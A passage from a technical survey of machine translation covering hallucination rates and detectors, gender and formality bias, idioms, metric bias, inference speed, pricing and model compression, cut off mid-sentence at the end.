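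A third explanation is exposure bias. A model trained only to continue correct translations never learns to recover from its own mistakes. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with a German–English model trained on medical text. Human raters found hallucinations in 1 to 2% of its medical translations but in 33 to 35% of its translations of legal texts, IT texts, the Koran and film subtitles. The model translated *Wir haben ihn gefunden* ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". It translated a warning against listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a phrase typical of medicine leaflets.

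To see why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation was more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a model that had begun with "Do not" could easily continue with text unrelated to the source. On medical text, the correct beginning was so much more probable that the model rarely started with the wrong words.

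This also helps explain why wider beams made translations worse. A wide beam retains improbable beginnings, and some of them lead to hallucinations whose later tokens are highly probable. The share of hallucinations on unfamiliar text rose from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with a beam of 50 in the version of the model with the better BLEU score.

Minimum risk training reduces exposure bias because the model learns from its own outputs. For each source $x$, the model generates a few candidates $\tilde{y}$ (four in this experiment), and training minimises

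$$\sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y}\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y},y),$$

where the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 and $\Delta$ is larger for candidates that differ more from the human translation $y$. This lowered the hallucination rate on unfamiliar text from 33% to 26%. Exposure bias is therefore only part of the explanation, unless the method corrects it poorly. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a simpler remedy, which replaces some of the correct tokens with random ones during training so that the model gets used to imperfect beginnings.

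### Rates across 100 translation directions

All of these experiments used small models for a single language pair. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro and a larger team measured hallucinations in more than 100 translation directions. They tested three sizes of M2M-100, Meta's dedicated translation model for 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest M2M-100. The table covers 64 directions to and from English, tested on Wikipedia text.

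| Model | Parameters | Low-resource, average | Low-resource, median | Mid-resource, average | High-resource, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M-100 small | 0.4 billion | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100 medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100 large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.034% | 0.000% |

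The average hallucination rates for low-resource languages are much higher than the medians because a few translation directions had very high rates. In directions such as Romanian–Armenian and Afrikaans–Zulu, the medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations. The automatic detectors used strict thresholds, so they probably missed many partial hallucinations.

Hallucinations were more common in translations out of English than into it. For the small M2M-100, the rates were 6.2% and 1.8%. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the same toxic text often appeared for different source texts. The team found exact copies of it in the web data used to build the training set, again as expected from Raunak and colleagues' experiment.

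Model size alone did not determine how often a model hallucinated. In low-resource languages, SMaLL100 hallucinated far less than a model 36 times its size, although its translations were not necessarily better. Its training data gave every language pair equal weight. Its decoder had 3 layers instead of 12, which may have made it rely more on the encoder's representation of the source.

The M2M-100 models did not consistently hallucinate more on medical text than on Wikipedia, whereas Wang and Sennrich's model hallucinated far more on subjects outside its training data. The M2M-100 models had trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web, so medicine was not new to them. Hallucination therefore becomes more likely when a text differs from the model's training data, whatever the text's subject.

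### How the errors changed with LLMs

The team also tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on English sentences with small faults such as misspellings. Its bad outputs were mostly in the wrong language, far too long, or comments that the sentence could not be translated. None contained the endlessly repeated characters common in dedicated translation models. ChatGPT's default settings sample each token at random, so some failures may have been unrelated to the faults in the sentences. Most of the failures disappeared when the team asked again.

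The comparison has no rate for ChatGPT on undamaged text, because the main detector needs access to the model's internals. The best evidence on such text comes from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes between instruction detachment (untranslated text and the wrong language) and source detachment (additions and repetition). An LLM asked to translate "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into Chinese added that the buyer had got it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

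Under this definition, a faithful translation into the wrong language counts as a hallucination. Wu and colleagues used an equally broad definition in their work on Gemma 2's translation features. Rates based on it cannot be compared with the rates for M2M-100.

The researchers built a test set called HalloMTBench from such failures:

1. They sampled 370,000 English sentences for each of 11 well-resourced target languages, about 4 million in total.
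2. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max translated all of them, producing about 16 million outputs.
3. Three LLM judges checked each output, and at least two had to agree that it was a hallucination.
4. Professional linguists reviewed the remaining cases and kept 5,435.

Seventeen LLMs then translated the source texts of these cases. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 33.2%, slightly lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Nearly all the others were below 58%, but Seed-X-PPO-7B, a translation model from ByteDance, reached 84%.

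### From 33% to 0.03%

HalloMTBench contains only sentences on which at least one LLM had failed, so a model that hallucinates on a third of them shouldn't be expected to do so on a third of ordinary translations. A third of the benchmark is about 1,800 sentences, or 0.04% of the 4 million that the researchers started with. The model may also have failed on sentences that the other models got right, which the benchmark can't measure.

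Older test sets have the opposite bias because they consist of sentences on which dedicated translation models failed. Wu and colleagues found that leading LLMs had a hallucination rate of 0% on these sets. This shows only that the LLMs did not fail on the same sentences, and they may still hallucinate on others.

Building HalloMTBench produced a better estimate for ordinary use. The four models produced 5,435 confirmed hallucinations in 16 million outputs, which is 0.03%, or one in 3,000. The rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts under 50 characters, where the model has little context. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

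This estimate could be too low because it leaves out any hallucinations the judges missed. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the human labels in at least 94% of cases for every type of hallucination. However, they measured agreement only on the 5,435 cases that the same judges had already flagged, so the figure does not measure how many hallucinations the judges missed.

Some of the confirmed cases may also be misclassified. In the paper's example of output in the wrong language, a model asked for Japanese wrote 小型武器 ("small arms") and two dates. The researchers classify this as Chinese, but it is also the normal Japanese term, and both languages write the dates the same way. Very short texts are more likely to be correct in two languages, so such mistakes could account for part of the high rate below 50 characters.

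The types of hallucination varied by model. Additions made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations, while 69% of GPT-4o-mini's were in the wrong language. A check that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate of invented content for the leading LLMs of late 2026. Ordinary human evaluations are far too small to measure a rate as low as 0.03%, since a sample of 500 sentences would contain no cases about 86% of the time. The four models in HalloMTBench date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may do better or worse.

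In the smallest languages, invented content is still obvious without careful measurement. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that hallucinations were common across LLMs translating into English from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. In many cases, every translation of a set of medical conversations was invented. Some outputs stayed on topic, while others were new texts built around one word of the source. Many had religious themes, and many contained racist, sexist or violent content or misinformation. Dedicated translation models showed the same weakness in low-resource languages in 2023.

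### Explanations and inventions

Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation software company Language Weaver, studied additions that LLMs made in commercial translation. Earlier research had categories for loops and for outputs fully or partly detached from the source, and Vasileva and Sim added one for plausible additions of only a few words. In their main example, an LLM translated an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into a Dutch one about North Korea's programme. The table compares this addition with others they found.

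| English source | Addition in the translation | Basis in the source |
|---|---|---|
| its nuclear and ballistic missile program | North Korea's | None in this sentence |
| a view of the sea | "breathtaking" | None |
| The large, color screen | "bright" | None |
| NSW government architect | New South Wales, written out | The abbreviation |
| a hospital A&E | "emergency room" | The abbreviation |
| Al's was around the corner | Al's "shop" | Implied, if Al's is a shop |

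The last three rows show what translators call explicitation, which means stating what the original readers would have understood without help. An Italian reader may not know what A&E stands for, so the longer version is the better translation.

Like "Al's shop", "North Korea's" replaces something implicit with something definite. A translator could reasonably add the name if an earlier sentence in the article mentioned North Korea, but if the article was about Iran, the accusation would be against the wrong country. Whether the addition is justified depends on the rest of the document, which a system that receives one sentence at a time doesn't have.

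Whether an addition is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the text. A hotel might be happy with an added "breathtaking" in the description of its view, but a buyer could hold a seller to an added "bright" in a product description. In a sworn translation, even a helpful explanation may have to go in a note rather than in the text.

### Comparing the detectors

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested several detectors on the 3,415 labelled German–English translations. They set each detector's threshold so that it found 90% of the hallucinations, then measured its precision, the share of flagged translations that were hallucinations.

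| Signal | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached only |
|---|---|---|
| Model probability | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| Mutual entailment (XNLI) | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| Quality estimation (COMET-QE) | 14.2% | 6.0% |

Flagging translations at random would give about 9% in the first column of figures and 3% in the second.

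Model probability is the average log-probability of the output's tokens. It needs no extra computation, and Guerreiro and colleagues found it the best of the detectors they tried without a reference translation. But a model can assign high probability to an invented sentence if it has memorised that sentence.

Source contribution is the share of each prediction that comes from the source rather than the earlier output, averaged over the whole translation. It can detect translations that ignore the source altogether, but it can miss a few invented words because they hardly change the average. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) also builds a detector from such contributions. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so they cannot be used on closed commercial LLMs.

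Sentence similarity can help detect invented content in any system's translations. A separate model turns the source and the translation into vectors that should be close together if the meanings match. Mutual entailment instead uses a classifier to check whether each sentence follows from the other. Because it checks both directions, it also flags many translations with missing content.

The quality estimation model was the worst at finding outputs fully detached from the source text, although these are the most serious errors. It gave hallucinations and milder mistakes similar scores, probably because its training data contained few terrible translations.

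The ranking may not hold for other languages. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) collected natural hallucinations and omissions in 18 translation directions and found that conclusions from a single language pair mostly did not hold for others. It has fewer than 200 examples per direction, all from a dedicated translation model. *OTTAWA* (2024) uses the same data to test a word aligner designed to find both kinds of error.

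Vasileva and Sim compared word alignment with quality estimation for finding additions in LLM output. Their alignment method links words in the source to words in the translation, then flags any run of two or more unlinked words in the translation. For quality estimation, they used their own model, with extra training on artificial additions. The table lists precision, then recall (the share of additions found).

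| Test data | Additions | Quality estimation | Word alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24 texts, very bad and perfect translations only | 54 of 4,901 | 86% / 80% | 89% / 100% |
| Cases reported during post-editing | 22 of 44 | 100% / 36% | 95% / 95% |
| Cases from the company's developers | 239 of 955 | 98% / 54% | 20% / 34% |
| Small additions in Italian | 22 of 197 | 100% / 18% | 22% / 77% |

The WMT24 results look excellent because the data exclude all translations of middling quality. The Italian test is much harder. Quality estimation found only 4 of the 22 small additions, while alignment found 17 but also raised 59 false alarms. Only three of the false alarms were true explanations of the "New South Wales" kind. Many of the rest came from alignment errors or free phrasing, as when the English "get" became three Italian words. The five additions that alignment missed were single words,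 such as "breathtaking". Sentence similarity, the best detector in the German test, was also inadequate for such small additions.

LLM judges can in principle compare meanings and decide whether the source supports an addition. In HalloMTBench, the judge is prompted to check whether the translation adds specific facts, with a box bought on Amazon as an example. Vasileva and Sim cite research from 2024 in which LLMs beat a leading quality estimation model at detecting hallucinations in high-resource languages and matched it in low-resource ones. No one has measured how often judges miss an insertion such as "North Korea's".

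### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 translated sentences (0.5%) contain invented content. A detector that finds 85% of them will flag 42 or 43. If it also flags 2% of the 9,950 sound translations, it raises 199 false alarms. Only about 18% of its flags are correct.

In general, if a share $p$ of the sentences is affected, the detector finds a share $r$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

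$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,p}{r\,p+f\,(1-p)}.$$

The table applies the same detector to 10,000 sentences with different rates of hallucination.

| Sentences affected | Hallucinations found | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 100 | 98% |
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 199 | 18% |
| 0.03% | 2.6 | 200 | 1% |

Many test sets are closer to the first row than to real use. Better recall would not help much, because even if a detector found all 50 hallucinations in the middle row, only 20% of the translations it flagged would be hallucinations. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 68%.

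In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) show how easy it is to misread such flags. They trained a detector for translations from Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, into English. Half of its training examples were correct human translations, and the other half contained artificial errors such as swapped names, changed numbers and reversed meanings. On a similar test set, it separated good translations from bad ones much better than model probability or sentence similarity did. Its output also depended on the source, since it flagged every correct translation that they paired with the wrong Sinhala sentence.

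Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran the detector on translations of 1,485 sentences by each of eight dedicated models. The number of flags ranged from 51 for the smaller version of NLLB to 433 for OPUS-MT. But the detector had wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct translations in the earlier test, and at that rate it would flag about 67 of 1,485 translations even if all were correct. The 51 flags for the smaller NLLB and the 70 for the larger one could therefore all be false alarms. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that the flags are not confirmed hallucinations and that the detector often flags harmless synonyms.

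A detector with 18% precision is still useful if the sentences it flags get a second check. In the example above, a reviewer would read about 240 sentences instead of 10,000. If an LLM judge first checked those 240, keeping 90% of the real hallucinations and dismissing 90% of the false alarms, about 58 sentences would remain, and two thirds of them would contain invented content. This assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's. The judge would do worse if the same plausible wording caused errors in both.

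### Replacing a bad translation

Guerreiro and colleagues proposed DeHallucinator, a method for repairing hallucinated translations. When the model assigns a translation a suspiciously low probability, DeHallucinator generates several new drafts with random parts of the network switched off, scores them and keeps the best. This raised the share of correct translations among the flagged ones from 33% to 85% and cut the hallucination rate by two thirds. The scorer was COMET-QE, one of the worst detectors in the table above. It probably works better here because most of the new drafts are reasonable, and comparing reasonable drafts is closer to what it was trained to do.

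One remedy with an LLM is to request the translation again, which corrected most of ChatGPT's failures in 2023. This works when the failure came from random sampling, but a model that associates missile programmes with North Korea may again insert the country's name where the source doesn't mention it.

Hallucinations are easier to correct with a system from a different model family. In the 2023 comparison, M2M-100 models often failed to correct each other's detached hallucinations, which is unsurprising because they shared training data. NLLB and ChatGPT improved the translations much more, and NLLB was generally the better replacement in low- and mid-resource languages.

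For an organisation that translates with an LLM, the easiest check to add is a program that lists names, numbers and dates in the output that have no counterpart in the source. It would catch "North Korea" and Tmall but also flag some harmless expansions, such as "New South Wales", so a person or a second model has to decide which to remove. Very short texts, such as labels and headings, should go to the model with their context. In languages like Dinka and Kanuri, where a model can invent whole sets of translations, nobody should rely on a translation until a speaker of the language has compared it with the source.

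## Gender, formality and literal phrasing

An LLM that writes "North Korea's programme" where the source has only "its programme" adds a fact that it could have left out. Other additions are hard to avoid because the source lacks a detail that the target language normally expresses. The Turkish sentence *O bir doktor* can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor", because Turkish uses *o* for "he", "she" and "it". Similarly, "Can you sign here?" in German is *Kannst du hier unterschreiben?* to a friend and *Können Sie hier unterschreiben?* to a customer. A human translator can look for the answer elsewhere in the text or ask the client, but a machine usually produces one version without indicating that another was possible.

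### How a frequency becomes a stereotype

Greedy decoding can exaggerate a gender imbalance in the training data. Suppose that 70% of the training sentences about a doctor use "he" and 30% use "she". A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives "He" a probability of 0.7 when it translates *O bir doktor*, so greedy decoding produces "He" every time. Similarly, if 80% of the sentences about nurses use "she", every nurse becomes a woman in translation.

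Sampling would preserve the 70:30 split, but each pronoun would still be a guess. A system translating one sentence at a time could therefore change a doctor's gender between paragraphs. It could also switch between the informal *du* and the formal *Sie* when translating "you" into German. Film subtitles contain a lot of *du* and manuals a lot of *Sie*, so the system may wrongly use *du* for a friendly sentence in a bank's letter.

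In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) tested Google Translate on Hungarian, which has gender-neutral pronouns. They found errors against both sexes, but far more often against women. The pronouns in the English translations matched Hungarians' perceptions of each job better than they matched employment statistics.

It is less clear what an unbiased system would do. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues point out in *Assumed Identities* that a single translation of an ambiguous sentence need not be biased, but a pattern over many sentences can be. They compare such patterns with an equal gender split and with labour statistics. These standards can conflict with accuracy. If 90% of plumbers are men, a system that always writes "he" is right 90% of the time but wrong about every woman. A system that writes "she" at random in 10% of cases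 matches the statistics but is right only 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

### When the sentence contains the answer

In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, collected 3,888 English sentences of this kind into a test called WinoMT. The sentences are almost evenly split between men and women, and between roles that fit gender stereotypes and roles that contradict them. A system translates the sentences into a language with grammatical gender, an alignment program finds the translation of "doctor", and a grammatical analysis determines its gender. The doctor in the opening example should be *la doctora* in Spanish, but the example translation has *el doctor*.

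The table shows some of the results for 2019. The last two columns are differences in F1 score, in points.

| System and target language | Correct gender | Lead for men over women | Lead for stereotypical roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Google Translate, Russian | 37.7% | 36.8 | 11.4 |
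| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |

Microsoft's German translations were equally good for men and women, but much better for people whose jobs matched gender stereotypes. An evaluation that compared only the two sexes would have missed this difference.

A system can make these errors because the right answer requires identifying whom "her" refers to. Associating "doctor" with a masculine noun is simpler, and it gives the right answer often enough that training may not correct it. Stanovsky and colleagues tested the effect of a second stereotype by adding "pretty" before the women's job titles and "handsome" before the men's. Google's accuracy rose by 10.4 percentage points in Spanish and 11.2 in Russian, although the pronoun already indicated the person's gender.

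The automatic analysis agreed with human annotators in 87% of cases, close to the 90% agreement between humans. Some of the Russian translations counted as errors may still be normal Russian. A Russian sentence can refer to a female professor with the masculine noun *professor* and a feminine verb, and a program that looks only at the noun would count her as a man.

### What newer studies find

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested Llama 2, an open LLM from 2023, on sentences with a clear cue to a person's gender. Llama 2 used the right gender for 80.8% of the men and 23.3% of the women. When there was no cue, Llama 2 and TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 with further training on multilingual text, both used the masculine about 85% of the time. The instruction-tuned TowerInstruct used the feminine in about 25% of the sentences without a cue, and it also made better use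 of cues when they were present.

Later LLMs still default to masculine translations. In early 2025, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems translated sentences such as "The clever assistant finished the work" for *GENDEROUS* (2025), combining 30 occupations with 15 adjectives and labelling the results by hand. Averaged over Greek, German and Spanish, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a masculine translation 77% of the time, compared with 71% for Google Translate and 70% for DeepL. EuroLLM 9B had the lowest share, 66%, partly because more of its translations were wrong in other ways. In Dutch, 60 to 75% of translations were neutral, because most Dutch job titles apply to anyone.

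The systems translated traditionally male and mixed jobs as masculine almost regardless of the adjective. The gender varied much only for traditionally female jobs, where "pleasant" and "shy" made a feminine translation more likely.

Two other studies support the finding. *ConGA* (2026) reports that two systems translated people of unspecified gender as men far more often than as women. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, found a systematic preference for masculine forms in translations from Basque.

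GPT-4o is well behind the leading LLMs of late 2026, so its 77% is not an estimate for them. Gender was still an active subject at WMT, whose 2025 proceedings include a test suite for first-person sentences, where some languages mark the speaker's gender. The 2026 programme on Machine Translate includes one for occupations and male defaults in Turkish–English translation. WMT (2026) justifies such suites by the risk that serious errors become "hidden in the average". Gender errors are likely to be hidden this way because a wrong pronoun affects only one word in an otherwise good translation.

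### Asking for both versions

Google Translate began offering a choice between feminine and masculine versions of some translations in 2018. An LLM can do the same if prompted. Hackenbuchner and colleagues asked GPT-4o for all possible gender alternatives for 30 sentences without adjectives. The table leaves out errors and outputs that combined a masculine and a feminine form.

| Target language | Versions per sentence | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or inclusive |
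|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 2.4 | 47% | 50% | 2% |
| German | 3.8 | 29% | 29% | 17% |
| Spanish | 2.6 | 43% | 39% | 8% |
| Dutch | 2.7 | 7% | 36% | 54% |

A request for every gender should produce about as many feminine versions as masculine ones, so these balanced shares show that GPT-4o could follow the instruction, not that its default had changed. The list of versions helps a person who can choose from it, but a program that publishes translations automatically still needs a rule for choosing. EuroLLM handled the same request badly, praising the user for thinking about gender and then giving few usable translations.

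Neutral wording in the source does not reliably solve the problem either. When the researchers changed the sentence to "The assistant finished their work", neutral translations remained rare in Greek, German and Spanish. The two online services sometimes translated the singular "firefighter" as a plural. In Dutch, 70% of GPT-4o's translations were neutral, but the other systems mostly used "his" or "her".

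If the user knows the person's gender, the simplest remedy is to state it in the prompt. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (2020) describes a similar approach from before LLMs, in which developers improved translations by labelling the training sentences with the speaker's gender. Fine-tuning an LLM for translation can weaken its response to instructions about gender, so a fine-tuned model needs testing before anyone relies on this remedy.

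### Formal and informal "you"

Instructions to the model work better for formality than for gender, because a client can often choose one level of formality for a whole text. A bank knows that it addresses customers as *Sie* in German, but it may not know the gender of every doctor mentioned in its letters.

A single instruction is not enough for dialogue. Two characters in a German novel may start with *Sie* and change to *du* when they become friends, while a child and a teacher use different forms with each other throughout. The prompt needs to list which form each character uses with each of the others, and where that changes. Vietnamese requires even more information, because its words for "I" and "you" depend on the speakers' ages and relationship. A WMT26 paper on English–Vietnamese translation evaluates appropriateness with "dyadic profiles", according to its title in the programme.

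There is little evidence on how well current LLMs control formality. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* reports an 83% pass rate for the leading systems, but that figure covers all four kinds of instruction in WMT's 2026 task, so a system could do much better or worse on formality alone.

### Metrics that prefer one gender

A metric can favour one gender even if the translation system does not. For *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) took English texts that give a person's occupation but not their gender, and added Turkish and Finnish versions. An LLM then wrote a masculine and a feminine translation of each text in each of 11 languages, differing only in the words that depend on gender. Both translations are equally correct, so a fair metric should score them the same.

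All ten metrics in the study gave significantly different scores to masculine and feminine versions of a translation. CometKiwi-22's scores differed by an average of 0.01. That average ignores which version scored higher, and the study doesn't compare it with the effect of other harmless changes of wording, so its size is hard to interpret. The direction of the differences is more informative. The metrics favoured masculine versions most strongly for ships' engineers and plumbers, and feminine versions most strongly for fashion models and child care workers. The preferences for masculine versions were also larger. A control metric that never receives the source showed the same pattern of preferences, so at least part of the preference must come from how familiar the words are in the target language.

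Filandrianos and colleagues also report larger differences for English sources than for Finnish or Turkish ones in seven target languages. This is probably an artefact of one metric, UvA-MT, which ran only on English sources. Its average difference was 104% of its range of scores, which is impossible if the range covers every score. The English average for the seven languages is 23.4%. If that average includes UvA-MT's 104%, removing it leaves 14.4%, almost the same as the figures for Finnish (14.3%) and Turkish (14.4%).

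A metric's slight preference for one gender matters most when developers use the metric to select translations or train a model. If two candidate translations differ only in gender, even a 0.01 difference in score decides the choice every time.

### Why translations sound translated

A translation can get gender and formality right and still sound foreign. Linguists call the traits that mark a text as translated "translationese". *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) lists wordy explanations, simplification, overly literal phrasing and a smaller vocabulary among these traits. It proposes that human translators accept them to save mental effort on difficult passages, giving up some fluency for accuracy, and tests this on professional translations and simultaneous interpreting.

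Machine translation systems can also pick up translationese from their training data. Translators wrote much of the target text in parallel data, so a dedicated translation model learns to write as they do. An LLM learns its English mostly from text that was never a translation, which is the main reason to expect freer phrasing from it. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT models of the time translated less literally from English than dedicated models, especially in sentences with idioms.

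The advantage may not last through later training, because fine-tuning on parallel data exposes an LLM to translators' habits again. The WMT26 programme includes a post-editing method for "LLM Translationese", which suggests that some researchers still consider it a problem but does not show how common it is.

### Idioms and the price of freedom

The Turkish idiom *Ağzı kulaklarına vardı* describes a very happy person. Word for word, it means "his or her mouth reached his or her ears".

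| Translation | Result |
|---|---|
| Her mouth reached her ears. | Keeps the words but sounds like an injury |
| She was very pleased. | Keeps the feeling and loses the smile |
| She was over the moon. | Replaces the idiom with another and loses the smile |
| She was grinning from ear to ear. | Keeps the feeling and the smile |

All four translations also had to specify a gender. "She was over the moon" sounds most natural to some readers, but it works poorly if the next sentence says that she hid her smile behind her hand. To translate the idiom well, a system has to treat the words as a unit and keep as much of the image as the context requires. It also has to detect when a phrase is literal, as when someone physically kicks a bucket.

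Current LLMs do not translate idioms reliably. In 2025, irrelevant material in the prompt worsened Claude Sonnet 4's translations of idioms. At WMT26, Han and colleagues presented a test suite for "blind spots" based on AlphaMWE, a multilingual collection of multiword expressions.

Freer phrasing can also reduce accuracy, as it did when Qwen3-32B repeatedly revised its own drafts. A single score can hide this trade-off. RATE, the protocol that Popov and colleagues used with their linguists, scores accuracy and fluency separately, with five levels of severity. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy. The human translators may have been careless, or moved further from the source to write better prose. RATE also divided eight systems into seven clusters, whereas WMT's own ESA ratings gave only two. Most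 of that improvement probably came from the annotation rather than the protocol, because the researchers' own ESA ratings gave six clusters.

### Checks to run

1. Translate 50 sentences in which the source leaves the person's gender open, and count the results. If a system chose each gender half the time, the number of masculine translations would fall between 18 and 32 in about 95% of tests. Staliunaite, Cheng and Vlachos, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, suggest also checking the model's probabilities, which should remain uncertain when the source is ambiguous.
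2. Test cues in pairs, such as "The mechanic said he was late" and "The mechanic said she was late". Count a pair as correct only if both translations are right. A system that always uses the masculine gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs.
3. Have a person label the gender. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with human ones for DeepL's Greek (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but hardly at all for Dutch, where it marked neutral job titles as masculine.
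4. Search each document for a mixture of formal and informal forms. In German, *du*, *dir* and *dein* are easy to find, but *Sie* at the start of a sentence can also mean "she" or "they", so a reader has to check those cases.
5. Change only the gender in 50 good translations and score both versions with the metric in use. If the scores consistently favour one gender, don't let that metric choose between gendered versions.
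6. Ask a native speaker who cannot see the source to mark unnatural phrases, and a bilingual reader to mark changes of meaning. Include idioms and the same phrases used literally, and keep the two sets of marks separate.

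## Speed, cost and human revision

After choosing a system and a prompt, users have to decide how to run the system and who, if anyone, should read the output before it is released. Machine translation is now so cheap that human checking accounts for nearly all the cost of a checked translation.

### From 30 seconds to half a second

Pang and colleagues report in *Salute the Classic* that their fine-tuned Llama 2 took an average of 30 seconds to translate, while their encoder-decoders took 0.3 seconds. They attribute the gap to the LLM's size.

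Larger models are slower because a model has to read all its weights from memory for every token it generates. Llama 2 7B takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An Nvidia A100, the chip Pang and colleagues used for training, reads up to 2,000 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds and a 50-token sentence about 0.35 seconds. The encoder-decoder probably had around a thirtieth as many parameters, so size could explain a thirtyfold gap in speed but not a time of 30 seconds. The paper doesn't describe the hardware, software or batching behind that figure. The most likely cause is slow software, and long test paragraphs and a beam of 5 would have added to the delay.

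Later measurements support this. *TRAC* (2026) reports 0.68 seconds per sentence for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.84 for Llama 3 8B. In *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent's 7-billion-parameter translation model took 0.45 seconds for texts of about 50 tokens, roughly the same as Microsoft Translator, and its 1.8-billion-parameter version took 0.18. *Context-Aware Subtitle Translation on CPU* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that translates a subtitle in about half a second without a graphics chip.

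For large jobs, the number of texts a machine can process at once matters more than how long it takes to translate one sentence. The machine can read the model's weights once for a whole batch of texts. In one 2026 test, Google's Gemma 3 12B produced 78 characters per second when translating one text at a time and 626 when translating 16 together.

### What the services charge

Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists its dedicated model at $20 per million source characters. Its translation LLM costs $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million of output, so the total is about the same. AWS lists a DeepL subscription at $12,000 a year for 480 million characters, or $25 per million for a customer who uses the full allowance.

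Providers of general LLMs charge by the token. The table shows the cost of translating a million English characters into German, based on the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and a separate OpenAI price list for Luna. It assumes 250,000 source tokens, another 250,000 for instructions and glossaries, and 300,000 tokens of German. The last column adds another 300,000 tokens for hidden reasoning.

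| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16 | $28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4 | $7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.35 |

At list prices, a mid-range LLM costs less than a conventional translation service. Customers who can wait up to eight hours get a further 40% off. But prices reflect business decisions as well as computing costs, and a small dedicated model may still be cheaper to run on the user's own hardware.

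Reasoning is the least predictable part of the cost, because providers charge for the hidden reasoning tokens as output. *Building Large-Scale English-Romanian Literary Translation Resources with Open Models* (2025) estimated that translating three million fables with OpenAI's o3 would cost $12,600 to $25,200 with little reasoning and $30,600 to $61,200 with a lot. Sentences also cost more in languages that a tokeniser splits into many small pieces, unless the service charges by the character.

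### Making a model smaller

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. In a simple 4-bit scheme, a group of weights shares a scale $s$, and each weight $w$ becomes a whole number $q$ between −8 and 7, so that $w \approx s\,q$. With $s=0.1$, a weight of 0.23 becomes 2, which stands for 0.2. Many of these rounding errors cancel out when the network adds up thousands of products. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the model to about a quarter of its size, so the processor reads less data from memory for each token. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026), on a small language of Mexico, reports that switching to 8-bit weights and faster software cut the time for a request on an ordinary processor from 137.5 seconds to about 2. The study doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

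Pruning removes parts of the network. Some parts contribute nothing to the task, such as Gemma 3's image processor and the vocabulary entries for scripts that a Czech–German translator never needs. Removing whole layers or working neurons is riskier because it alters the input to every later layer. Developers usually fine-tune the remaining network to recover some of the lost quality.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can learn from the teacher's finished translations or from its probabilities for each next token. In the second case, training minimises

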